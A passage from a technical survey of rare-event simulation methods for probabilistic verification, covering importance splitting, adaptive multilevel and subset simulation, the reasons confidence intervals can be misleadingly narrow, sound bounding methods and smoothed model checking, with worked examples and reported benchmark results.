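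A standard illustration is a neutron that has to cross a thick shield. Very few neutrons get through, but every one that does must first get a tenth of the way, then two tenths, and so on. Suppose an analyst marks m such levels on the way to failure, the last being failure itself. Let p_k be the probability that a run reaches level k before it ends safely, given that it has reached level k − 1. Then

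p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m.

A probability of one in a million can be a product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which takes only about 900 independent runs to measure with a 10% standard error. To estimate p_k, the analyst needs runs that start from the states where runs typically enter level k − 1, which the previous stage of the simulation supplies.

### The fixed-effort algorithm

The simplest version simulates the same number of runs, n, at every stage:

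1. Start n runs from the initial state. Stop each one when it reaches level 1 or ends safely.
2. Save the state in which each successful run entered the level, and record the share of runs that succeeded.
3. Choose n starting states from the saved ones, using some of them several times.
4. Continue from each starting state with fresh random numbers until the run reaches the next level or ends safely.
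5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last level. Multiply the recorded shares to estimate p.

The estimate is unbiased. In step 3, the program can draw the starting states at random or use each saved state about equally often. Rubino and Tuffin recommend equal use, which gives a smaller variance.

If no run reaches some level, which is called extinction, the algorithm has nothing to copy and returns zero. If one p_k is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, the chance of extinction at that level alone is 37%. The average over many repetitions is still correct, because the nonzero estimates tend to be too high and offset the zeros.

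### The example walk, level by level

In the example walk, the natural levels are the positions 2 to 20. From position i, the probability of reaching i + 1 before 0 is h(i)/h(i + 1), which is

(2^i − 1)/(2^(i+1) − 1).

The nineteen probabilities are therefore 1/3, 3/7, 7/15, 15/31 and so on, approaching one half. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product is exactly 1/(2^20 − 1).

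For small errors, the squared relative standard error of a product of independent estimates is about the sum of their squared relative errors:

r² ≈ (1/n) × the sum of (1 − p_k)/p_k.

Here each term is 1 + 1/(2^i − 1), and the sum is 20.6. A 10% standard error therefore takes about 2,060 runs per level, or 39,000 in total. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) uses the same sum in a confidence interval based on the normal distribution.

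The runs average about 14 steps, so the whole estimate takes roughly 530,000 steps. For the same precision, crude simulation takes about 315 million steps and the swapped walk takes 2,700. Using only the even positions as levels would reduce the number of runs to 30,000, but the runs would be longer and take about 580,000 steps in total.

This walk is unusually easy to split because it moves one position at a time. Every run that enters level 7 enters it at position 7, so the saved states are identical and the nineteen estimates don't affect one another. The analyst can get a sound upper bound by computing a Clopper–Pearson limit for each level with δ/19 and multiplying the limits. With 2,060 runs per level, this bound is typically about three times the true p.

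In most models, runs can enter a level in many different states, some much closer to failure than others. The few states that the program happens to save affect every later stage. Copies of the same run are also not independent, because they share a history. The usual remedy is to repeat the whole algorithm R times and compute an interval from the R estimates. These estimates are independent and unbiased, but the only maximum known for them in advance is 1. As with importance weights, a sound upper bound based only on that maximum would usually be no lower than about 3/R, which is no better than the bound from R crude runs. In practice, analysts use normal approximations, which are not sound.

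### Fixed splitting and RESTART

Fixed splitting splits every run that reaches a level into c copies. If the program starts n runs and splits them at m − 1 levels before failure, each copy that fails adds 1/(n c^(m−1)) to the estimated failure probability.

The right number of copies is 1/p_k, which keeps the population roughly constant. With fewer copies the runs die out, and with more they multiply exponentially. On the example walk, making two copies at each of positions 2 to 19 produces an average of one failing copy per four starting runs. Making three copies instead would produce about 370 failing copies per starting run. Making two copies only at the even positions, where four would be right, would produce an average of one failing copy per 2,048 starting runs.

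With fixed effort, the number of copies can't grow out of control, because n is set in advance. Fixed splitting needs less memory, because a program can follow one copy to its end before returning to the next, while fixed effort has to finish each level before starting the next. Rubino and Tuffin also show that fixed splitting has logarithmic efficiency when every level has a single entry state and the same probability p_k, and each run that reaches a level is split into exactly 1/p_k copies. Its squared relative error is then m(1 − p_k)/(n p_k), which grows only in proportion to the number of levels, m. Fixed effort with a constant n doesn't quite have this property, because its errors compound from level to level, but the difference is small while n is much larger than m.

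They calculate that, for fixed effort in the same simplified setting, the total number of runs is smallest when each level has a probability of e^-2, or about 0.135. They drop a factor of 1 − p_k, and keeping it moves the optimum to about 0.2. The exact choice matters little, as the two sets of levels for the example walk show.

Many of the simulated steps belong to runs that have fallen far back and will almost certainly end safely. RESTART, a version of splitting from 1991, ends a copy when it falls below the level where it was created and lets only the original run continue. In Russian roulette, the program ends a falling run with probability r and otherwise multiplies its weight by 1/(1 − r). Both methods keep the estimate unbiased. Ending every run that falls several levels would bias it, because a few of those runs would have climbed back and failed.

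### Importance functions

The height of the walk is an obvious measure of progress. Most models have no obvious measure, so the analyst must supply an importance function, which scores how close each state is to failure. The levels are values of this score. The ideal score is h, the probability of failure from each state, because every state in which a run can enter a level then has about the same chance of reaching the next level. But as in importance sampling, h is what the analyst is trying to find.

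Splitting can work with a less accurate approximation to h, because only the order in which the approximation ranks the states matters. If the state is a single number and failure means exceeding a threshold, any strictly increasing score gives the same result once the analyst moves the levels to match.

With two numbers the choice is harder. Rubino and Tuffin report a test with two queues in a row, where customers leaving the first queue join the second. Failure means that the second queue reaches 30 customers before the system empties. If x1 and x2 are the numbers of customers in the queues, the three scores in the test were

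h1 = x2,

h2 = [x2 + min(0, x1 + x2 − 30)]/2,

h3 = x2 + min(x1, 29 − x2) × (1 − x2/30).

The obvious choice, h1, ignores the first queue. It gives a state with 10 customers in the second queue the same score whether the first queue is empty or holds 20 customers who will soon join the second. Its variance was significantly higher than that of h2 and h3, which account for the first queue and performed about equally. In the largest test, Russian roulette hardly changed the variance with h2 or h3, but it reduced the number of steps enough to cut the variance for a given amount of computation by more than 60%.

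### Deriving the score automatically

A program can score each state by searching backwards from the failure states and counting the transitions between that state and failure. Fewer transitions give a higher score. This method has worked on many models, but it doesn't account for the time left on each of the model's timers, which can determine whether failure is close.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde et al., 2025) gives an example with a backup power supply and the electricity grid. The system fails only if the grid fails while the supply is already down. The supply fails after 9.8 to 12 time units and takes at most 0.1 to repair, while the grid fails after 18 to 20. The supply's first breakdown is always repaired before the grid can fail, so the quickest route to system failure needs the supply to break down twice, each time after little more than 9.8 time units,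 and the grid to last almost 20. If the timers are ignored, the system is two events from failure whenever both parts are working. With the timers included, failure is four events away if the supply's first breakdown is due at 9.9 and the grid's at 19.9, but 14 events away if the grid's is due at 18.4.

Their method also searches backwards, but for each configuration of the system it records the ranges of timer values from which failure is a given number of events away. During simulation, the program looks up the current timer values in these ranges. They tested it on a system of four components that must fail in a particular order, with a failure probability of about 5.2 × 10^-7. In 30 minutes, the best time-sensitive score gave a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.4 × 10^-7. The score that ignores timers gave plus or minus 7.0 × 10^-7, which is too wide to be useful. Crude simulation gave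 plus or minus 3.6 × 10^-7, but that width is unreliable because it is based on a single failure. Searching back 22 events was too far, since ten are enough to cause the failure. The extra levels took up computation, and the interval did not contain the reference value.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) adds two improvements. The first redraws the timers as the run proceeds, from their distributions given the time already elapsed. This doesn't change the model, and a run no longer has to begin with exactly the right combination of timer values to reach failure. The second ends any run that can't reach failure in the time remaining. The table gives the half-widths of the 95% intervals after 20 minutes on the same four-component system. The ranges cover two settings each of fixed effort and RESTART.

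| Method | Half-width, in units of 10^-9 |
|---|---|
| Crude simulation | 140 |
| Splitting, timers ignored | 120 to 160 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive score | 26 to 32 |
| The same, with redrawn timers | 6.6 to 20 |
| The same, also ending hopeless runs | 3.1 to 12 |

The narrowest interval was 45 times narrower than the one from crude simulation, which would need about 2,000 times as many runs to match it. Splitting with the wrong score was no better than crude simulation. However, the system was built to show the value of timing information, and the gain depends on the model. If every timer can take any positive value, redrawing makes the time-sensitive score identical to the simple count.

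The same tests included a larger fault tree with a failure probability of a few in 10^8. Crude simulation produced no failures in 17 million runs. Two of the splitting variants gave 95% intervals of (2.7 ± 0.08) × 10^-8 and (3.2 ± 0.14) × 10^-8. These don't overlap, so at least one misses the true probability, perhaps because the runs rarely found one of the routes to failure.

### Levels set by the runs themselves

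Even with a good score, badly spaced levels cause extinction or waste computation. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it goes. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, set out a version for Markov chains:

1. Simulate n runs to their ends, and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Let Z be the k-th lowest of these highest scores. Discard every run whose highest score is Z or less.
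3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows the survivor until its score first exceeds Z, then continues to its end with fresh random numbers.
4. If K runs were discarded, multiply the estimate, which starts at 1, by (n − K)/n.
5. Repeat from step 2 until Z passes the last level before failure. Multiply the estimate by the share of the current runs that failed.

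K can be larger than k because several runs may have the same highest score. In the example walk, about two-thirds of the runs never rise above position 1. Even with k = 1, the algorithm discards them all at once and multiplies the estimate by about 1/3, so it finds the same nineteen levels as before. Ties also occur in models with continuous states, because a copy that begins at the survivor's highest point and never rises further ties with the survivor. A program that discards exactly k runs regardless of ties can give a biased estimate.

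Earlier proofs that the method is unbiased covered only an ideal case, in which the score is h and each new run is an exact draw from the runs that pass Z. Bréhier and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for any score, any n and any k, provided that the program handles ties as above. Analysts can therefore check their results by comparing estimates from different scores, which should agree on average. But a poor score can still give a very large variance, and most estimates may then fall below p, with a rare high one making up the difference. Intervals from different scores can then fail to overlap, an effect known as apparent bias.

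The adaptive algorithm has to store whole runs, because the points where it will copy them aren't known in advance, and it must compare all the runs before each round. Both requirements make the work hard to divide among many computers. Jegourel and colleagues suggest using a quick adaptive simulation to find good levels, then estimating p with a fixed-level algorithm that stores only the current state of each run.

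### The last-particle version

If ties are impossible and k = 1, each round discards only the lowest run. After M rounds the estimate is

(1 − 1/n)^M.

In the ideal case, the total number of replacements M has a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/p). For a run with highest score X, define T = −ln(the probability that a run's highest score exceeds X). T has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, replacing the run with an independent draw from the runs that score higher adds another independent exponential amount to T. The successive values of T at each of the n places therefore form a Poisson process with rate 1. A run passes the failure threshold when T exceeds ln(1/p), so M is the number of events before ln(1/p) in n independent processes.

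*Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) presents this argument in a general form and traces its results to several earlier papers, including one by Guyader and others from 2011. The argument gives an exact confidence interval for p. If a and b are the exact lower and upper confidence limits for the mean of a Poisson distribution, given an observed count of M, the interval for p runs from e^(−b/n) to e^(−a/n).

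Estimating a probability equal to the example walk's with a 10% standard error takes n = 1,390 runs and about 19,300 replacements. If M is exactly 19,300, the 95% interval is 7.7 × 10^-7 to 1.13 × 10^-6. The required n grows only in proportion to ln(1/p). *Moving Particles* (2014) points out that, in the ideal case, the work can also be split among computers without losing precision. If K computers each use n runs, their total number of replacements is Poisson with mean Kn ln(1/p), the same as for one computer with Kn runs.

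The interval is exact only if each replacement is an independent draw from the right distribution. In practice, each replacement is a modified copy of another run. Unless the score is ideal, how far the replacement goes depends on which run the program copied, so M may not follow a Poisson distribution.

### Subset simulation

Some models have no steps at which to copy a run. An engineer may draw a set of random loads and material strengths, compute the stress in a bridge, and count a failure if the stress exceeds a limit. Au and Beck introduced subset simulation for such problems in 2001. It also works through a series of levels, but it produces new samples by making random changes to old ones:

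1. Draw n sets of inputs and compute the score of each.
2. Set the first level so that a fixed share of the samples, often 10%, lie above it.
3. From each of those samples, start a Markov chain. Propose a small random change to the inputs, and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the original distribution. Also reject any change that would take the score below the level.
4. Continue until there are n samples above the level, then set the next level in the same way.
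5. When the next level would lie beyond the failure threshold, use the threshold itself. Multiply the shares.

In the earlier example, a standard normal variable exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10^-5. If each level is set so that 10% of the samples from the previous level exceed it, the levels fall near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the values above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the estimate is about 0.1^4 × 0.32. If the samples at each level were independent, a 10% standard error would take about 3,800 samples per level, or 17,000 to 19,000 in total. Crude simulation needs 3.2 million, and importance sampling with a shifted mean needs about 450.

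Each chain starts from a sample that already follows roughly the right distribution, so it needs little or no time to settle. But its samples are not independent, and when a proposed change is rejected, the chain repeats the previous sample exactly. If the correlation between the results of neighbouring samples is 0.6 and is multiplied by 0.6 with each further step, the variance of the estimate is up to four times as large as with independent samples, and the standard error up to twice as large. Larger changes make accepted samples less alike but are rejected more often, so the analyst has to balance the two effects.

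This dependence also rules out the simple, sound bound used for the example walk. The analyst can estimate the correlation from the chains and widen the interval to account for it, but a chain that has never left one region of failures provides no evidence that another exists.

### What splitting and importance sampling require

Importance sampling is difficult when the simulator's internal probabilities are inaccessible, and automated methods for it are much less developed for models with general waiting times than for Markov chains. Splitting uses the simulator as it is, and only requires the program to save its complete state, restart from there with new random numbers, and score each state. The saved state must include a record of the run's progress towards satisfying the property. Jegourel and colleagues note that for some nested properties with time limits, this record can grow in proportion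 to the limit.

Splitting also needs a gradual route to failure. If a single step with probability one in a million takes the system from normal operation to failure, there is no intermediate state at which to copy runs. Importance sampling can make that step more likely.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compares tools that use importance sampling or splitting. The table gives 95% intervals after 30 minutes from DFTRES, which uses importance sampling, and MODES, which uses splitting where it can.

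| Failure | Reference value | DFTRES | MODES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue overflows before it empties | 9.23 × 10^-10 | 9.2 × 10^-10 ± 2 × 10^-14 | 9.1 × 10^-10 ± 8 × 10^-11 |
| Queue overflows within 565 time units | 9.0 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-8 ± 5 × 10^-9 | 9.1 × 10^-8 ± 3 × 10^-9 |
| Long-run overflow in a network of seven queues | about 7.6 × 10^-15 | not supported | 8.3 × 10^-15 ± 4 × 10^-16 |
| Computer system fails | 2.2 × 10^-4 | 2.2 × 10^-4 ± 1 × 10^-7 | 2.2 × 10^-4 ± 5 × 10^-6 |
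| Avionics system fails | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 ± 1 × 10^-6 | 9.7 × 10^-6 ± 7 × 10^-7 |

The first two rows use the same network of three queues. Importance sampling was thousands of times more precise on one question. On the other, its estimate was too low by a factor of seven, and its interval excluded the reference value. The seven-queue network has general waiting times, which DFTRES can't handle. The systems in the last two rows usually fail after only a few events. MODES found no useful importance function for them and used crude simulation instead, which was still slightly more precise than importance sampling for the avionics system.

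## Why rare-event intervals can be too narrow

Rubino and Tuffin give an example in which importance sampling reports half the true failure probability with an apparent error of only 1.5%. Their system has four components of two types, which can break and recover. A run starts when everything works, and it ends in failure if the system goes down before everything works again. The failure probability p is about 2η², where η is a small number that controls how rare breakdowns are. The altered model raises the chance of a further breakdown to 0.8 whenever some component is already broken. Each row of the table comes from 10,000 runs:

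| η | True p, about | Estimate | 95% interval | Half-width / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2.03 × 10^-4 | 1.81 to 2.25 × 10^-4 | 11% |
| 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-6 | 2.37 × 10^-6 | 1.56 to 3.19 × 10^-6 | 34% |
| 2 × 10^-4 | 8 × 10^-8 | 6.48 × 10^-8 | 1.58 to 11.4 × 10^-8 | 76% |
| 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-8 | 9.95 × 10^-9 | 9.80 × 10^-9 to 1.01 × 10^-8 | 1.5% |
| 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-12 | 9.95 × 10^-13 | 9.80 × 10^-13 to 1.01 × 10^-12 | 1.5% |

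Only the first three of the five intervals contain the true value. The reported error falls from 76% to 1.5% just as the estimate becomes inaccurate.

### The missing route

The system can fail by two routes, each with an original probability of about η². The altered model leaves the initial state unchanged. In other states, it divides the 0.8 among the possible breakdowns in proportion to their original probabilities, so a step that was η times as likely as its alternative is still η times as likely. Only one of the routes contains such a step.

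| | Common route | Rare route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | η² | η² |
| Probability in the altered model | 0.64 | 0.8η |
| Weight of a run | η²/0.64 | η/0.8 |
| Contribution to the mean | η² | η² |
| Contribution to the mean squared weight | 1.6η⁴ | 1.25η³ |

At η = 10^-4, 10,000 runs take the rare route 0.8 times on average, and there is a 45% chance that none of them takes it. In that case, all the runs follow the common route and have nearly the same weight, so the calculated interval is narrow and lies around η². But the rare route accounts for half the mean and more than 99.99% of the variance, and an interval calculated from the true variance would be about 150 times as wide.

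The third row of the table matches a simulation in which exactly one run took the rare route and supplied 39% of the estimate. Such a large share from one run is a visible sign that the interval may be too narrow, but this sign is absent in the next row. The interval's coverage is about 55% at η = 10^-4 and below 1% at η = 10^-6.

At η = 10^-4, the alteration reaches a 10% standard error in about 310,000 runs, compared with 5 billion for crude simulation. But an analyst could not tell from the output after 10,000 runs that more are needed. One who planned to stop once the half-width fell to 5% of the estimate would stop after about 860 runs, with a 93% chance of never having seen the rare route.

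These errors usually make a system look safer than it is. The large overestimates that keep the estimate unbiased are rare and easy to notice. At η = 10^-6, a single run by the rare route makes the estimate about 63 times too high, but this happens in fewer than 1% of repetitions. An analyst who sees the resulting very wide interval will probably investigate, but has no reason to when the interval is narrow.

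A simulation can miss a route to failure even in a simple system. Bai and colleagues describe a case equivalent to estimating how often a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4.04. If the altered model moves the mean to 4, a run lands below −4.04 with probability 4 × 10^-16. A simulation of ordinary size therefore produces no runs there, and its estimate is about 46% too low. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that, as the thresholds move outwards together, the true relative error grows exponentially while the error calculated from the sample usually looks moderate.

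Bai and colleagues point out that an estimate 46% too low still has the right order of magnitude. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the most likely region accounts for nearly all of p as failures become rarer, so the error from missing the other regions eventually becomes negligible. This depends on having found the most likely region, and on the others being much less likely.

### Why the variance is harder to estimate than the mean

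An estimate of p can be accurate even when its interval is wrong. Suppose one run in a million has a weight of 1,000p and every other run has a weight of 0.999p. The average weight is p, and the standard deviation of one run is also about p, as it is for the swapped walk. With 10,000 runs, the true standard error is 1% of p. In 99% of repetitions of the 10,000 runs, no run has the larger weight. The estimate is then only 0.1% too low, but the sample variance is zero, so the interval is a single point that excludes p.

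In general, if σ² is the true variance of one run's contribution and m4 is the average fourth power of its deviation from p, the variance of the sample variance is about

(m4 − σ⁴)/n.

In this example m4 is about a million times p⁴. Even with 10,000 runs, the standard error of the sample variance is ten times the true variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that the same problem affects comparisons between methods, because analysts usually choose the one with the smaller sample variance. A method that has missed a route can appear to be the best.

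Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, report that the sample variance is usually orders of magnitude too small and very occasionally enormous. They prove that, for a large class of repairable systems, reliable estimation of the variance is a strictly stronger property than bounded relative error.

Bounded normal approximation is an intermediate property. It requires the average cubed deviation, divided by σ³, to stay bounded as failures become rarer, which limits how far the estimate's distribution can depart from a bell curve. In the four-component system, this ratio grows like 1/√η. *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation* (Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin, 2005) discusses the property and extends it to account for computing time.

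### The same fault in splitting

Splitting copies the runs that score highest, so it can miss a route to failure that the score does not measure. Suppose the example walk could also fail through a sudden fault at its first step, with the same probability as reaching 20. Splitting by height with 2,060 runs per level has only a 0.2% chance of producing that fault. The estimates centre on half the true p when no run has the fault, and are around 250 times too high when one does.

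Subset simulation can also miss a separate region of failures, because its Markov chains explore by small changes. Breitung (2017) constructed examples of this in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*. In the simplest, the inputs x and y are independent standard normal variables, and failure means x > 4 or y > 5. Nearly all failures have x > 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10^-5, compared with 2.9 × 10^-7 for y > 5.

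At first, however, the score rises faster with y than with x. Its rise with x speeds up only once x passes 3.5, and its rise with y slows once y passes 2. Among the 1% of inputs with the highest scores, only about one in a hundred has a high x. Breitung used 500 samples per level and kept the best tenth, so on average only half a sample with a high x remains at that stage. Once none is left, the chains have almost no chance of reaching the high-x region, and the estimate tends towards 2.9 × 10^-7, about 110 times too low. Breitung's plots show the samples moving in the wrong direction. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) confirms the true value with 100 million crude Monte Carlo samples.

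In another of Breitung's examples, one input has a normal distribution up to 3.5 and a much heavier tail beyond it. Samples near the centre do not reveal the change, so the chains move towards failures in the other input. Those failures have a probability of a few in a billion, while the heavy tail contributes nearly two in a million. Breitung compares this to extrapolating a material's behaviour past its elastic limit.

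Even when subset simulation misses no region, its usual intervals are doubtful. Breitung repeated a standard textbook example 500 times and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, so an interval built from their mean and standard deviation was not meaningful. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normally distributed, which suggests computing the interval on a logarithmic scale. This improves the interval's shape but doesn't account for any region the simulation missed.

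Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, attribute such failures to the shape of the input domain or of the score, and propose a branching version to improve the method. The documentation page *Subset sampling method* for OpenTURNS, a widely used open-source program, warns that counterexamples exist.

### Measured coverage

Bai and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals from importance sampling contain the true value. Their three test problems each have several regions of failure: a sum of random terms, a ten-step random walk, and a small neural network that misreads a handwritten digit after random noise is added to the image. The altered model moved the mean towards either the most likely region alone or many regions at once. Each interval used 10,000 runs, and in most cases they repeated the experiment 100,000 times. The ranges cover values of p from about 10^-2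 down to 10^-26.

| Problem | Normal interval, one region | Normal interval, many regions | Wider interval, one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of random terms | 92–95% | 95–96% | over 99% |
| Random walk | 89–95% | 86–96% | 99–100% |
| Digit recognition | 87–95% | 93–95% | 98–99.6% |

The normal intervals' coverage fell short of the nominal level by up to nine percentage points, and including every region did not always help. For the random walk with one region, coverage first worsened and then recovered as failures became rarer. The wider interval, which adds a margin for large weights, always had coverage above 95%.

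These shortfalls are small compared with the four-component system's, probably because an optimisation program or a formula had already located the most important region in each problem. The values treated as true were also estimates. In the rarest digit-recognition case, the reference value came from 10 billion crude runs and still had a margin of about 5%, not much smaller than the margin of the intervals being tested, so the 95% coverage there is weak evidence.

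In another experiment, Bai and colleagues let the random walk fail in either direction but altered the model to favour only one. At one setting the interval was (9.4 ± 0.6) × 10^-8, and the true value was 1.9 × 10^-7.

### Methods that restore soundness

**A proven cap on the weights.** If no failing run can have a weight above b, the analyst can use Hoeffding's inequality or, usually better, the bound by Maurer and Pontil. The latter is an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance V but adds a term for runs that the sample may have missed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

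p ≤ average weight + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

In the four-component system, the largest possible weight is about η/0.8. At η = 10^-4, a sample that misses the rare route still gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2 × 10^-7, nearly all of it from the last term. This bound is six times the true p, but it is valid and about 2,500 times lower than the bound from 10,000 crude runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.5 × 10^-6.

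A sound upper bound requires a proven cap on the weights of failing runs. For normally distributed inputs, sampling from a mixture with one component for each failure region provides such a cap. If a run fails when a normal variable is above 4 or below −4.04, an equal mixture centred on those two points gives a cap of 2e^-8, or 6.7 × 10^-4. With 10,000 runs, the sound upper bound is then typically about 7% above the estimate, compared with 3.5% for the normal approximation.

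If the mixture leaves out a region, the calculated cap doesn't apply to runs that land there, and the guarantee fails. Bai and colleagues' wider interval has this limitation when it uses one region, so they prove its coverage only in the limit as failures become rarer. Finding every region can also be impractical. For the digit-recognition network, finding the first 100 regions took a week of computation, and more remained.

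**A simpler model that is provably worse.** Suppose the analyst can assign each state i a number H(i) that is 1 at failure and satisfies

H(i) ≥ the sum, over all next states j, of P(i, j) H(j),

where P(i, j) is the original transition probability. The altered model moves from i to j with probability P(i, j)H(j)/H(i) and uses any remaining probability to stop the run and count it as safe. Along a run, the factors H(i)/H(j) cancel, so every failing run has the same weight, H(start). As with the swapped walk, a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of runs that fail, multiplied by that weight, is therefore a sound interval for p.

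H doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the chance of stepping up in the example walk varies with position but never exceeds 1/3. Then H(i) = 2^(i−20) satisfies the inequality, so every failing run has weight 2^-19. If the chance is actually 0.3 everywhere, p is 5.8 × 10^-8 and about 3% of the altered runs fail. Estimating p with a 10% standard error then takes about 3,200 altered runs, compared with 1.7 billion crude runs.

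For a larger system, H can be the failure probability in a simpler model that is small enough to solve exactly. The analyst must then prove that the simpler model is at least as prone to failure. One way is to run both models on the same random numbers, which is called a coupling, and show that the simpler one is never further from failure. Jégourel and colleagues cite a paper by Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny that combines coupling with importance sampling, *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*. The difficulty is finding a simple model that is provably more prone to failure, but not so much more that failures become rare again in the altered runs.

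Arief and colleagues developed a two-stage method for systems whose internal workings are unknown, such as driving software. It first collects simulated situations by any rare-event method and trains a neural network to separate failures from safe outcomes. It then adjusts the network's threshold until the "safe" region includes only situations that can be proved safe from the data. All other situations form a deliberately enlarged failure set. An optimisation program finds all the important regions of this set, and importance sampling estimates its probability, which is at least p.

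The proof of safety assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation causes a failure, increasing any of its inputs can't prevent the failure. Any situation whose inputs are all at or below those of a known safe one must then be safe too. If the assumption holds, a poorly trained network makes the bound looser but not wrong. But the assumption would be false for a car that collides at moderate speeds but brakes early at high ones, and the network may then classify an entire region of failures as safe. The final estimate also needs a sound interval, and the mixture's cap on the weights can be used to compute one.

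A defensive mixture, which draws some runs from the original model, needs no knowledge of the failure regions, but its sound bounds are usually no better than those from crude simulation. It also does little to reveal routes to failure that are missing from the sampled runs. For example, at η = 10^-4, the original four-component model takes the rare route with probability 10^-8, and the altered model takes it 8,000 times as often.

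### Checks that can only detect trouble

Repeating the whole simulation independently shows whether the estimates vary more than the width of their intervals implies. At η = 10^-4, the estimates from twenty repetitions of the four-component simulation would almost certainly differ widely, because repetitions that include the rare route give estimates more than twice as high as the others. At η = 10^-6, there is an 85% chance that all twenty would miss the rare route and give estimates of about half the true value. Repeating with a different alteration or score is a stronger test, because it may sample routes that the original misses.

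An analyst can also check how much of the estimate comes from the few runs with the largest weights. A large share indicates that the variance estimate is unreliable. A small share does not establish that it is reliable, because the observed weights do not reflect routes to failure that no run took.

If the true p is known, repeated experiments can measure the coverage directly. Cancela and colleagues recommend recording, for each experiment, the lowest confidence level at which the interval would contain p. If the intervals are exact, these levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 95% of them are at or below 0.95. This test can be run on a version of the model that is small enough to solve or has more frequent failures, but passing it there doesn't ensure that the method works on the real problem. For example, the four-component simulation gives good results at η = 10^-2 but fails at η =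 10^-4.

Crude simulation of the real model avoids that problem and gives a sound upper bound, though the bound may be loose. It is good at exposing large errors. In Breitung's first example, 100,000 crude runs have a 96% chance of containing a failure if p is 3.2 × 10^-5, but only a 3% chance if p is 2.9 × 10^-7. Smaller errors take far more runs to detect. If importance sampling estimates p at one in a million and the true value is two in a million, it takes about 17 million crude runs to detect the difference reliably.

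## Models with uncertain parameters

A model's failure probability depends on rates and probabilities that analysts often know only roughly. Assume the model's structure is right, and let θ stand for these uncertain values. The failure probability is then a function p(θ). Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, call it the satisfaction function because it gives the probability, at each θ, that a run satisfies the property, here failure.

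Using the best estimate of θ can badly understate the risk. Suppose the example walk's probability of stepping up is equally likely to be 0.4 or 4/15. That probability averages 1/3, but the failure probability averages 7.5 × 10^-5, 79 times its value at 1/3.

### Average, typical and worst cases

An analyst may want the average of p(θ) over a distribution of plausible values of θ, the share of those values for which p(θ) exceeds the target u, or the largest p(θ). Suppose p(θ) is 0 for 99% of values and 0.01 for the rest. The average is then 10^-4, the share above u = 0.001 is 1%, and the largest p(θ) is 0.01.

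The simplest simulation draws a fresh θ for each run. Every run then fails with probability 10^-4, independently of the others, so a Clopper–Pearson interval for the average failure probability is valid. But the results would have the same distribution if p(θ) were 10^-4 for every θ, so we cannot distinguish the two cases with any number of such runs. By Markov's inequality, the share of θ with p(θ) ≥ u is at most the average divided by u. Here that bound is 10%, while the true share is 1%.

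The difference matters when many systems have the same θ. Over 10,000 missions, both cases produce one failure on average. If p(θ) is always 10^-4, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. In the other case, if all missions share one θ, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 100.

Drawing a single θ and using it for every run is worse. In the example, 3 million runs would have a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in a million, a hundredth of the average. That bound is valid only for the θ drawn. To learn how p(θ) varies, the analyst needs several runs at each of many values of θ.

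### Smoothed model checking

Estimating p(θ) separately at many values of θ takes many runs. Smoothed model checking needs fewer because it also uses the runs at one value to estimate p(θ) at nearby values. Bortolussi and colleagues justify this with a theorem about continuous-time Markov chains. If the transition rates depend smoothly on θ and polynomially on the state, and the property has a time limit, then p(θ) has derivatives of every order. This is because θ affects only how probable each run is, which changes smoothly, and not whether the run is a failure.

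Their method fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. For a single parameter, the covariance between the values at x and x′ is

σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/λ²),

where σ² sets how much the function varies and λ sets how far apart two points must be before their values can differ much. The method has four steps:

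1. Choose a grid of values of θ, and simulate a few runs at each.
2. Start from a Gaussian process as the prior, and convert its values to probabilities with the normal distribution function.
3. Update the prior with the number of failures at each grid point. No exact formula exists for this step, so the program uses an approximation called expectation propagation.
4. Read off an estimate and a 95% credible band at any θ, including values between the grid points.

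The method was tested on a process whose events arrive at an unknown rate between 0.5 and 5. The property was that fewer than four events occur in one unit of time, and its probability can be calculated exactly. The grid had 46 rates, and each row of the table averages 20 repetitions.

| Runs at each rate | True values outside the 95% band | Runs at each rate for the same error without smoothing |
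|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 34 |

Smoothing therefore reduced the number of runs by a factor of 3 to 11. The saving reported for an epidemic model is larger, mostly because ordinary simulation used 5,000 runs per grid point and smoothed model checking used 10. Ordinary simulation took 13 minutes, about 520 times as long as the 1.5 seconds for smoothed model checking.

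### Why the bands are not sound

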